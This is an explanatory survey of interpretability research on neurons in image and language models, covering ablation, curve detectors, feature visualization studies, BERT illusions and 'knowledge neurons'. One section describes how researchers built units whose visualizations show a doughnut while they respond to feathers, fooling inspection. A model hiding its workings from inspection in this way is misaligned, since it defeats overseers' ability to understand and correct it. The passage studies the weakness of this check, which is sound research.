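In an AlexNet trained on places, Zhou and colleagues removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. No unit they removed lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

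Looking for the worst-hit class among 365 is bound to turn up some large drops in accuracy by chance, especially with only 200 test pictures per class. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by rotating the layer's activations at random, removing one of the resulting directions, and rotating back. Accuracy on the worst-hit class fell less than when they removed a real unit, both in AlexNet and in a newer network, ResNet-18.

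They also repeated the comparison of rankings. Removing the more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to accuracy on the worst-hit class. Both teams were therefore right about what they had measured. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, from 2019, similarly reports that some units matter for most classes, others only for particular classes and some not at all.

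The class a unit responds to most selectively is still an unreliable guide to the unit's role. Zhou and colleagues used each unit's selectivity for each class to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when the unit was removed. They were right for only 38% of units, though that is far better than guessing among 365 classes.

### Ski resorts without snow

Copies are less of a problem when researchers remove units in groups, as Bau, Zhu and colleagues did in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, again trained on 365 kinds of place. For each kind of place, they ranked the units by how much removing each one hurt recognition. They ranked the units on the training pictures and ran the final test on new ones, so units that had ranked high by luck would gain no advantage.

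The four most important units for identifying ski resorts were ones that Network Dissection had labelled as detecting snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without these four, accuracy at identifying ski resorts fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Guessing would score 50%, because the test gives equal weight to ski resorts and to all other places. Removing larger groups of units gave a clearer contrast.

| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts against other places | All 365 places |
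|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

The same pattern held across all 365 places. Removing the 20 most important units for a place reduced accuracy for that place to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. So the network depends on small groups of units to recognise particular places, and the units outside each group can't take over, at least without retraining.

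Removing the 20 units must also have hurt recognition of places other than ski resorts, so they are not "ski-resort units". Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, and one class out of 365 can account for at most 0.27 points, even if the network goes from recognising all of its pictures to none. This fits Bau and colleagues' explanation that the network combines units for things like snow and trees differently for each place. They also found that units important for many places matched their labelled concepts better than units important for only one place or none.

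The experiment can't confirm that the units' labels are correct. Bau and colleagues chose the units by their importance and then looked up their labels. If the "snow" unit responded to any large white area, removing it would hurt the recognition of ski resorts just as much. Ablation shows that the network needs whatever the unit detects, but identifying what that is still requires tests on the inputs.

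Bau and colleagues' experiments with a network that generates pictures are more direct in this respect, because they chose the units by their labels. The network produced pictures of churches and their surroundings from random numbers. They switched off the 20 units that best matched trees in the finished pictures. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees shrank by 53.3%. Buildings remained, and the network filled in walls and windows where trees had hidden them.

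Switching on 20 "door" units added doors in a size and style that suited the building. This worked on walls, and especially well where there was already a window, but almost never in the sky or on a tree. The units evidently help produce the objects they are named for, but other parts of the network also affect whether a door appears. Removing the tree units left nearly half of the tree area in place, so the network must have other ways of drawing trees.

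### Training a network to do without selective units

All these experiments removed units from a network that had learned to work with them. Leavitt and Morcos asked whether networks have to learn selective units in the first place. They added a term to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification loss}-\alpha\,\overline{S}$$

Here $\overline{S}$ is the average selectivity of the units, using the same measure that Morcos had used. Training discourages selectivity when $\alpha$ is negative and encourages it when $\alpha$ is positive.

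Discouraging selectivity did surprisingly little harm. In a ResNet-18 trained on a small version of ImageNet, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. Even with selectivity at 0.12, accuracy was no worse than in the ordinary network. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy from the start, and in the ResNet-18 accuracy eventually fell to about 25%.

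Networks evidently don't have to learn as much selectivity as they normally do. This is compatible with the results on ski resorts, because a network that has learned a snow unit may depend on it even if another network, trained differently, would have managed without one. Understanding an existing network therefore still requires studying the units it has.

One reason to be careful about what the penalty removed is that the selectivity score depends on a unit's baseline. A unit that averages 1 for its favourite class and 0 for everything else scores 1. Adding 10 to all its activations lowers the score to about 0.05, even though the unit separates the classes exactly as well as before. However, Leavitt and Morcos checked that the changes in their networks went beyond such shifts, and a different measure of selectivity also fell.

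The other is that a network could keep selectivity in combinations of units, where the penalty doesn't apply. To test this, they searched each layer for the most selective combination. In general, the stronger the penalty, the less selective the best combination became, so selectivity had not simply moved into combinations of units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the best combinations stayed about as selective as in the ordinary network. Those layers are closest to the output, which has to tell the classes apart, and they are also where Bau and colleagues found most of their object detectors in VGG-16.

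## 2020 to 2021: curve detectors and a list of tests for a feature

Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and others at OpenAI studied ten curve-responsive neurons in InceptionV1, hoping to persuade sceptics that at least these detectors exist, or else to find out more precisely where the two sides disagreed. They chose curves partly because a short program can draw thousands of them and vary their angle while keeping everything else the same. This is much harder to do with school buses or favourable reviews, so earlier work on object detectors and the sentiment neuron had relied mostly on whatever the available data contained. The ten neurons are in an early layer called mixed3b, which is close enough to the pixels for the team to trace every chain of connections back to the input. The neurons also do something fairly difficult, since finding curves in ordinary photographs is arguably still an unsolved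 problem in classical computer vision.

Olah and colleagues say that each curve detector responds to curved lines and boundaries that have a radius of around 60 pixels and face a particular way. They exclude units that respond to whole circles, spirals, straight lines or sharp corners.

The team thought that people disagreed about such neurons partly because "it detects curves" can mean several things. They separated four claims.

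- Causality: the neuron responds to the curve itself, not to something that goes along with curves.
- Generality: it responds to many kinds of curve, whatever their colour, brightness or texture and over a wide range of radii.
- Purity: it has no meaningful second function, so it is not polysemantic.
- Family: together, the neurons cover curves of every orientation.

### The seven tests

The first test was feature visualization. Images generated to activate the curve neurons always showed curves, even when the team rewarded the process for making images that differed from one another. This is evidence against the neurons following something that merely accompanies curves. Everything in a generated image is there because it made the neuron fire more, whereas a photograph also contains things that have no effect on the neuron. But the method only shows what activates a neuron most, and the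 same neuron could respond weakly to something quite different.

The team therefore also looked at photographs from the whole range of activations. Curves in the expected orientation produced the strongest activations, and curves that were too flat, slightly turned or otherwise imperfect produced weaker ones. Straight lines left the neurons close to firing, and curves turned by more than 45 degrees inhibited them most. This test can reveal a second kind of stimulus that the top pictures alone might not show.

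Photographs can still mislead about what a neuron detects. Many of those that activated one curve neuron most strongly showed clocks. To find out which part of each picture activated it, the team multiplied the activation of each neuron in the previous layer by the weight of its connection to the curve neuron. They then generated an image from these products to show which earlier features raised or lowered the curve neuron's sum. For the clocks, these were features of the curved rim.

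Drawn curves are a more direct test because they contain no clock. The best raised activations to up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Changing a curve's colour or filling it in made little difference. Angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the team rounded off the corner. These results are evidence against the neurons responding to something that merely accompanies curves, or to a pattern found only in one collection of photographs. The tests also exposed a flaw: barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or curvature could shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations.

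The fourth test was to rotate photographs that activated one neuron. As they turned, that neuron's activation gradually fell and the neuron for the next orientation began to fire. A clock detector's activation should not fall in this way, since a clock turned 45 degrees is still a clock. The test also supports the claim about the family, although the ten neurons left two large gaps in the orientations they covered, and some smaller ones. Other neurons, which respond to curves in two different orientations, partly filled these gaps.

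The last three tests concern the connections between neurons. An earlier layer, 3a, contains simpler curve detectors. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each of these to a detector in 3b. When the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights lie along a curve, so the later neuron in effect detects a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. When the orientations are opposite, the weights are negative. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights of a second cause of firing, which is useful evidence of purity because it doesn't depend on having tried the right pictures. However, they didn't understand the role of many of the smaller weights.

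They then traced the curve neurons' output to later units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, so the network probably uses the curve neurons. This evidence is weaker than a good ablation test because a connection shows that one unit can influence another, but not how much worse the network would perform without that unit.

Finally, they tried to build curve detectors by hand, which they should have been able to do if their account of the algorithm was right. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a small program that set about 50,000 weights for hundreds of artificial neurons over five layers, without copying the weights in InceptionV1. Simple edge filters feed into line detectors, line detectors into short-curve detectors, and both of these into detectors for longer curves, with rotated copies of each. On drawn curves with a range of radii and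 orientations, the artificial neurons approximately matched those in InceptionV1.

This is probably the most demanding of the seven tests, because it is hard to build something that works from an explanation that is plausible but wrong. But the handmade version couldn't handle varied colours and textures as the original does. Its success is good evidence that the team understood the core of the algorithm, but much weaker evidence that they understood everything the original neurons do with a photograph.

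None of the seven tests compares the curve detectors with random directions or with an untrained network, the controls that had raised doubts about other units. Reading the weights partly makes up for this, because random weights wouldn't line up along curves. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, and in networks trained on images of places, though they called this evidence anecdotal.

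They acknowledged that the tests can't rule out a rare second stimulus that also activates the neuron, but they thought the same methods would work for other features, including ones nobody would have guessed in advance. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen neurons in 3a that respond to fine detail on one side and a smoother pattern on the other. This arrangement is common at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

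### The evidence for one neuron

Most of the detailed work with photographs was on one neuron, 3b:379. It fires in 11% of cases across ImageNet, and strong activations are exponentially rarer than weak ones.

Cammarata labelled over 800 images by hand, without seeing their activations, to check the neuron's response against a person's judgement. The team had divided the range of activations into equal intervals and drawn the same number of images at random from each, so that strong activations were well represented. He sorted the images into four groups: curves with the right orientation, imperfect curves, curves turned by more than 45 degrees, and images without a curve. The groups separated cleanly by activation, and the curves with the right orientation had the highest activations.

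This looks much less impressive given how often each level of activation occurs. Only a small fraction of the images that activate the neuron weakly or not at all show curves, but there are so many of these images that the neuron seems to miss most curves.

The team blamed this partly on labelling errors, which can matter a great deal when the neuron is silent for 89% of images. In a set of a million images, if Cammarata wrongly saw a curve in 1% of the 890,000 silent ones, that would add 8,900 "missed" curves, possibly more than the number of clear curves in the whole set. The team gave this as their reason for not reporting precision and recall. The reason is fair, but the neuron's hit rate on photographs is therefore unknown.

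They preferred to measure the contribution to expected value, which counts each image in proportion to how strongly the neuron fires for it. For images with label $c$, the share is

$$\text{share}_c=\frac{\int a\,p(a)\,P(c\mid a)\,da}{\int a\,p(a)\,da}$$

Here $p(a)$ is how common activation $a$ is, and $P(c\mid a)$ is the share of images at that activation with label $c$. For example, a neuron might stay at zero for 890 of 1,000 images, fire at 50 for 100 of them and fire at 500 for the other 10. The 10 strong activations are only 9% of its firings but half of its total output, because 10 × 500 = 100 × 50.

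Firings are weighted by activation because later neurons multiply each activation by a weight, so an activation of 500 affects them ten times as much as one of 50. Strong activations may matter even more than that, because some parts of the network keep only the highest value in each neighbourhood. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the output of neuron 3b:379.

The other 45% came from images in which Cammarata had seen no curve of roughly the right orientation. The team attributed this share to labelling errors and to noise that made the neuron misfire. They generated images of what had activated the neuron in such cases, and many showed faint curves he had overlooked. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had also begun to see afterimages of them, which made faint curves hard to judge. The team suggested that in these cases the neuron was better at detecting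 curves than a person.

A sceptic could still doubt this, because the generated images are made from the layer 3a features that contribute most to the neuron. Those features are mainly lines and short curves, so the images might look curved even when the photograph contains only a rough texture. This second look was also not blind. New raters could check whether the original photographs contain curves, or someone could erase the curves and see whether the neuron stops firing. Without such tests, some of the 45% might belong to a second function, although the drawn images and the weights make a large one unlikely.

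The 55% figure is also open to dispute. It includes curves that are too flat, slightly turned or interrupted by an angle, and it would be lower if every firing counted equally, because the share of curves rises with activation. The team regards weak responses to edges and angles as a natural by-product of how the network detects curves. A sceptic can reply that most of the neuron's firings are weak and that nobody has shown they are unimportant. One test would be to set all weak activations to zero and check whether the later circle and spiral units still respond normally.

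One person's labels for one neuron are weak evidence for general conclusions, but larger-scale labelling used to be expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports a method that chooses more informative images for raters and combines their answers more efficiently. The method cut the estimated cost of a large study of neuron explanations from $108,000 to $720.

### The neuron that detected cups

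In tests with drawn curves, neuron 4a:406, in the next layer, appeared to be a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responded confusingly at two other angles. Tests with photographs then showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. The rim of a cup seen this way is an ellipse, which would explain why curves at several orientations activated the neuron. The team concluded that "tilted three-dimensional circle" was a better description.

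The label "curve detector" would have been partly right, since curves do activate the neuron. But it would have described only part of the pattern, and the odd responses at the other two angles would have looked like noise or a second function. The team used this neuron to illustrate how subjective interpretation can be. The case also shows why drawn images are not enough on their own, because they only test ideas someone has thought to draw.

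### Do the generated images help people?

Applying all seven tests is slow. The team expected to spend a week on the curve neurons but spent months. For most units, researchers rely on generated images and photographs. Olah and colleagues considered the two together "already quite a strong argument", so it matters what people can learn from such images.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on units from many layers of InceptionV1. They showed people examples of what activated a unit most and least, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. People were right 82% of the time with generated examples and 92% with ordinary photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered almost four seconds faster on average with photographs. In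 a second experiment, they were right 72% of the time with generated examples and 91% with photographs.

Experts did no better than lay people. People did only slightly better on units picked for being easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. This counts against the suspicion that published examples are unusually flattering, at least for a task this easy. Borowski and colleagues deliberately made it easy by taking the two new photographs from opposite extremes of the unit's range.

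Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage when the question is about other photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that the point of explaining a unit is to show how it behaves on natural images. That is reasonable for prediction, but a person can predict a unit's response without knowing its cause. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes and its top photographs all show dogs, someone who mistakes it for a dog detector will usually still choose the right picture. Generated images are supposed to help by separating the eye from the rest of the dog, but this task doesn't measure that benefit.

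A second study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), tested whether people could tell which part of an image causes a unit to activate. The researchers made two versions of each photograph that strongly activated a unit, one with a square placed where it reduced the activation most and one with the square where it reduced the activation least. They then asked people which version activated the unit more. If an eye causes the activation, for example, someone who knows this should choose the version with the eye uncovered.

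People who had seen images generated to activate the unit strongly were right about 67% of the time. Those who had seen photographs, or a mixture of the two, did about equally well, and people who had seen no examples scored 60%. Always choosing the version that left the main object visible would have scored 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the other participants. The generated images therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs did, although they were supposed to be especially good at isolating what causes a unit to respond.

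The squares all had the same size and shape, so they couldn't always cover exactly the part that mattered. Results also varied widely between units. InceptionV1 divides each layer into parallel branches. The study drew its units from two of these branches, and the curve detectors in layer 3b are concentrated in another. Its results therefore concern the typical unit and the typical viewer, and they don't contradict the team's findings about curves.

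Even the good scores may overstate how much people understood. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task of choosing between two photographs for units in two other networks, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's activation range, which should have been almost useless. People were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a newer design. They could apparently use the weakly activating examples to work out what the unit did not respond strongly to and choose the other picture.

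Colin and colleagues devised a harder task, in which people clicked on the part of a new photograph that they thought would activate a feature. The study tested combinations of units instead of single ones, and showed people generated images as well as photographs with the active regions marked. In a related task, people described each feature in words and rated their confidence. Of the six networks, participants were most confident about DINOv2, where their clicks were least accurate. Feeling that one understands a unit at first glance is therefore weak evidence of understanding it.

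### Visualizations that show the wrong thing

The human studies assume that the generated image accurately shows what the unit responds to. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed that this assumption can be false. They built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose feature visualization shows a doughnut.

Let $F$ be the activation of a feather unit and $D$ that of a doughnut unit. They added a small classifier $E$, which gives 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a generated image. With a very large constant $k$, the deceptive unit's activation is

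$$A=\max(0,\;D-kE)+\max(0,\;F-k(1-E))$$

For a photograph, $E=1$, so the first term is zero and $A=F$, while for a generated image, $E=0$, so the second term is zero and $A=D$. This works because generated images begin as noise and never look quite like photographs, so the classifier can easily recognise them. It was right 99.49% of the time.

Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the units' visualizations show the Mona Lisa. Their second method, which needed no classifier, relied on the fact that generated images usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does. They added units that are inactive throughout the range of activations that photographs produce and dominate above it. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then gave nearly the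 same visualization, with no change in accuracy.

Networks trained in the usual way contain no such deliberate trick, but something milder may happen in them. If a generated "cat" is a good explanation of a cat unit, it should activate much the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues found that in ordinary networks, generated images and photographs largely activated different units. They also proved mathematically that feature visualization can be guaranteed reliable only if you already know a great deal about the network.

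This undermines the argument that a generated image proves what causes a unit to fire. The image shows something that makes the unit fire, but the cause may be different for photographs. Curve detectors are less vulnerable to this objection than most units, because the evidence for them also includes drawn curves, photographs and weights. Tracing the weights of the deceptive feather unit would reveal both the classifier and the connection to the doughnut unit.

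Researchers are still trying to improve the method. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that many images can excite a unit without resembling anything natural. The rules researchers add to keep the images realistic may introduce biases, in which case an image looks meaningful partly because of the rules rather than the unit.

### The missing curve detectors

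The gaps between the ten neurons' orientations remained unexplained until Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for curve detectors among combinations of neurons. She used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $b$ is a constant list, each $d_i$ is a direction, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly $d_i$ is present.

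When Gorton tested the directions with drawn curves, some closely matched the known curve neurons. Others filled several gaps by responding to curves in orientations that no single neuron covered. If these directions are real features of the network, the claim about the family was closer to the truth for directions than for neurons. The ten neurons do detect curves, but they are only some of the network's curve detectors.

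Gorton also examined one of the neurons that respond to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three directions, one for each of the two curves and one that still responded to both. She suspected that the third was a fault of the autoencoder. When she strengthened the penalty that keeps most directions inactive, the third direction's highest activation fell and those of the other two rose. That fits her suspicion, but it also means the list of features depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses. She described the work as a very early report that gives examples and does not try to show systematically how common they are.

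## 2021 to 2024: neurons in language models whose meanings did not hold

Researchers can't vary the topic of a sentence by degrees, as they can the angle of a curve, so they have often interpreted neurons in language models by reading the texts that activate each neuron most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this method can give the same neuron a different, equally convincing meaning for each new collection of texts.

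### One neuron, three topics

The final layer of Google's language model BERT produces a list of 768 numbers for each sentence, called the sentence embedding, which researchers commonly use as a summary of the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues, also at Google, treated each entry in this list as a neuron.

Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the ones that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked what songs mean, for example Eric Clapton's "Angel" and Tears for Fears' "Mad World". This looked like a neuron for song titles, or perhaps for a particular way of asking about them. But among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with a date and reported an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. Among 198,085 sentences from online novels, the top ones described someone taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket or a walkie-talkie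 out of a coat.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a fourth collection, 203,736 randomly chosen passages from Wikipedia, and picked neurons at random. Each test set contained ten sentences from one collection, which were either the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or chosen at random. Two people judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were random, and a pattern counted only if at least three sentences shared it.

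| Source of the ten sentences | Both people saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 neurons | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| 33 random directions | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| 29 random sets | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The people found far fewer patterns in random sentences, so they were not simply imagining patterns. But the patterns often changed from one collection to the next, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

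Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, as they had for image networks in 2013. The samples are small, so the study could have missed a difference of up to about 20 percentage points. The result may also not apply to neurons in general, because no activation function acts on the separate entries of a sentence embedding, so it has no privileged basis. BERT also has ordinary neurons inside its layers, which do have an activation function, and the study did not test those. (Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at two earlier layers and believed the illusion occurs there too.)

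The change of topic between collections would be just as misleading for an ordinary neuron, and anyone who had looked only at the Quora questions would have had no reason to suspect it.

### Why the pattern changes with the texts

The mistake resembles trying to work out what latitude measures from a list of one country's northernmost towns. The ten northernmost towns in Italy are Alpine places where many people speak German. The ten northernmost towns in Australia are hot and close to the sea. Each list has an obvious theme that is not what latitude measures.

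Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes, and the first two correspond to features of the map.

The first is that the collections occupy different regions. A simple classifier could identify with high accuracy which of the four collections a sentence came from, using only the sentence's 768 numbers. The most extreme sentences in any direction therefore come from a different region for each collection.

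The second explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar embeddings, so they tend to fill the top of a list together, as the white flowers could in image networks. To test this, the team compared the distances between the top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours in the whole collection. The two sets of distances overlapped more when people had seen a pattern (0.026) than when they had not (0.010). This difference supports the explanation, but identical sets would score 1, so overlaps this small don't show that it accounts for most of the patterns.

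The team also checked whether a few odd sentences caused the illusion. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of the Quora questions filled 48% of all the top-ten places. However, the illusion persisted when the team left out the most unusual 1% or even 10% of the questions.

The third cause is human error. One person saw patterns in only 56% of the sets they judged, while another recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets. At least one of them saw a pattern in just over half of the random sets.

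Bolukbasi and colleagues then distinguished three ways in which BERT might represent a concept.

- A global concept becomes more common as one moves in a certain direction, wherever one starts. On the map, the length of a day in June is like this, because it increases towards the north in every country.
- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but only within the region that one collection occupies. German becomes more common as one travels north through Italy, but not as one travels north through Australia.
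- A local concept is a cluster with no direction. The towns in a gold-mining district have a lot in common, but no compass direction leads to more and more gold mines.

A list of top sentences isn't enough to tell these apart, so the team also looked at the whole range of activations. They sorted each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Two of the 120 possible orders of five groups are steady, so chance would produce a steady trend for 1.7% of the pairs of neurons and words. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of pairs had a steady trend. Only 1.9% had one in all four collections, but the probability of that happening by chance for a given pair would be less than one in ten million if the collections were independent.

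So BERT's embeddings contain some global directions, although the top sentences are a poor way to find them. The steadiest trends were for very common words, such as "can", "is" and "are", and for the quotation mark. These trends fall far short of showing a neuron that tracks the meaning of songs, but the test used single words as a rough substitute for concepts, so it could easily miss a concept that people express in many different words.

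### Neurons said to store facts

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made the bolder claim that a handful of neurons in BERT express a particular fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They studied the ordinary neurons inside BERT's layers and chose them by their effect on the model's answers instead of by the texts that activated them most, so neither of the main problems with neuron 221 applies.

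These neurons belong to the feed-forward part of each layer. Each neuron responds to some pattern in its input, then adds its own fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the model's running total. Other researchers had compared these two steps to looking up an entry in a memory and returning its contents. Dai and colleagues suggested that the entries include facts.

They gave BERT sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". BERT has 12 layers with 3,072 of these neurons each, and every neuron got a score for its contribution to the correct answer:

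$$\text{score}=\bar w\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\bar w$ is the neuron's normal activation, and $P(\alpha\bar w)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is set to a fraction $\alpha$ of that value. The formula adds up the changes in probability as the activation rises from zero to normal. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 when the neuron is set to zero, the neuron's score is 0.15.

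Some high-scoring neurons might respond to a question's wording or grammar. To filter these out, the team used an average of almost nine wordings per fact and kept only neurons that scored highly for most of them. They adjusted the cut-off for each relation (such as "capital of") until an average of two to five neurons per fact remained, so the final average of 4.13 mostly reflects that target rather than a discovery about BERT.

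Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The changes were under 2% for neurons chosen only because they were highly active. These are relative changes, so a 29% drop takes a probability from 0.60 to about 0.43, and the model may still give the same answer.

The selection method also made the drop almost certain. By the definition above, a neuron gets a high score if the probability falls when its activation goes to zero. The team set the highest-scoring neurons to zero and found that the probability fell. This confirms that the selection worked, but it is hardly independent evidence that the neurons store facts.

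Better evidence came from texts that had not been used to select the neurons. The team collected web texts that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and hid the answer. The fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these texts, compared with 0.019 on texts that mentioned only Ireland. In the team's examples, the texts with the highest activations said that Dublin is Ireland's capital, while those with the lowest mentioned both places without saying so. Two facts about the same relation, such as two facts about capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, but facts about different relations shared almost none.

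Dai and colleagues also tried to edit facts, such as which city the model named as a capital. For each neuron they had linked to the fact, they took the list of numbers that the neuron adds to the running total, subtracted the embedding of the old answer and added eight times the embedding of the new one. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases, and in none when they edited random neurons instead.

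That effect is real, but it doesn't show that the old answer was stored in those neurons. If a neuron fires whenever someone asks about Ireland's capital, writing "Rome" into its output could make the model answer "Rome" even if the neuron had previously only made city names in general more likely. Random neurons are a weak control because many of them hardly respond to the question. A fairer comparison would use other neurons that are just as active when the model reads the question.

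In a last experiment, Dai and colleagues tried to erase whole relations by removing 20 neurons for each. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. For places of birth, it rose from 1,450 to 2,996, while for other relations it rose only 1.1%. So the damage was quite specific, although a starting value of 1,450 means the model was already very bad at predicting where people were born. For citizenship, perplexity rose from 28 to 38. They called both editing experiments preliminary.

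### The same method finds grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, used the same scoring method on a rule of grammar, which few people would call a fact. English speakers say "this horse" but "these horses". Niu and colleagues hid the words "this", "that", "these" and "those" in sentences and looked for the neurons that contributed most to the language model's correct choice.

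The method identified a plural neuron and a singular neuron in BERT. It picked out the plural neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and the singular neuron for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of the ones with "that". It picked out neither neuron for the opposite number. The method concentrated on a few neurons to a similar degree for grammar and for facts, and the neurons for both were in the same upper layers.

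This is a problem for the claim about facts. Dai and colleagues had assumed that a fact's neurons would stay the same when the wording changed, so they filtered out grammatical neurons as false positives. But the method finds neurons for a grammatical choice just as easily. It picks out any neurons that reliably raise the probability of a word, so finding a few for "Dublin" is not evidence that they hold knowledge about Ireland.

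Niu and colleagues then set the plural neuron to zero. Plural words such as "both" and "several", which the team had not used to find the neuron, became less likely, and most singular words became more likely. But "scattered" also became less likely. It can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but is more common with plural ones. The neuron therefore seems to track, at least in part, how often words occur together, and not just the grammatical rule.

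The effect was also too small to change many answers. On the four grammar tests for which they report figures, removing the neurons lowered accuracy by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points. For facts, they cite tests by Yao and colleagues, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the set of facts.

They also tested ROME, a related method from 2022 that edits the weights of a whole feed-forward layer instead of a few neurons. ROME nearly always changed the targeted answer, but the change did not spread to closely related sentences. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain.

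Niu and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward layers store patterns in how words are used, which people can often interpret, but not knowledge. This disagreement is partly about what "knowledge" means. A person who learns that Canada has moved its capital to Rome will also stop believing that Ottawa is the capital. A language model might store the association from Canada to Ottawa separately from the one from Ottawa to Canada, so that changing one would leave the other intact. In that case, failing the test would show only that the model stores facts differently from people.

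Requiring an edit to overturn the model's answer is also too strict a test of whether a neuron is meaningful, because two neurons out of almost 37,000 can contribute to an answer without determining it. Under the definition in *Zoom In*, which allows for noise, the plural neuron is a fairly good example of a meaningful feature. It affects words beyond those used to find it, in the direction you would expect from its name, with a few exceptions such as "scattered".

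Some neurons respond more when a text expresses a particular fact, and they raise the probability of the right word, but nobody has shown that they store the fact. Researchers still call them "knowledge neurons". *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025), for example, looks for them in models that handle both pictures and text. Its test is stricter than looking for a drop in one answer, because it also measures how well the model retains other knowledge when the neurons are off.

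### Explanations written by GPT-4

People can examine only a limited number of neurons by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had GPT-4, then the company's newest language model, write an explanation for each of the 307,200 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019.

First, as Atkinson and Feucht describe in *Automated Interpretability* (2024), GPT-4 received passages of text with the neuron's activation for each token (a word or piece of a word) and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron fires on. In the second step, GPT-4 saw the explanation and some text, but not the real activations, and predicted the activation for each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The last step was to calculate the correlation between the predicted activations $s_i$ and the real ones $a_i$:

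$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(a_i-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}}$$

The bars denote averages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For example, suppose the explanation is "years", and GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 0 and 10 for the words "born", "in", "Paris" and "1959". If the real activations are 0, 0, 0 and 3, the explanation scores 1, because the score ignores differences in scale.

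In a summary under the same title, OpenAI reports that over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* uses a slightly lower standard and reports that GPT-4's explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

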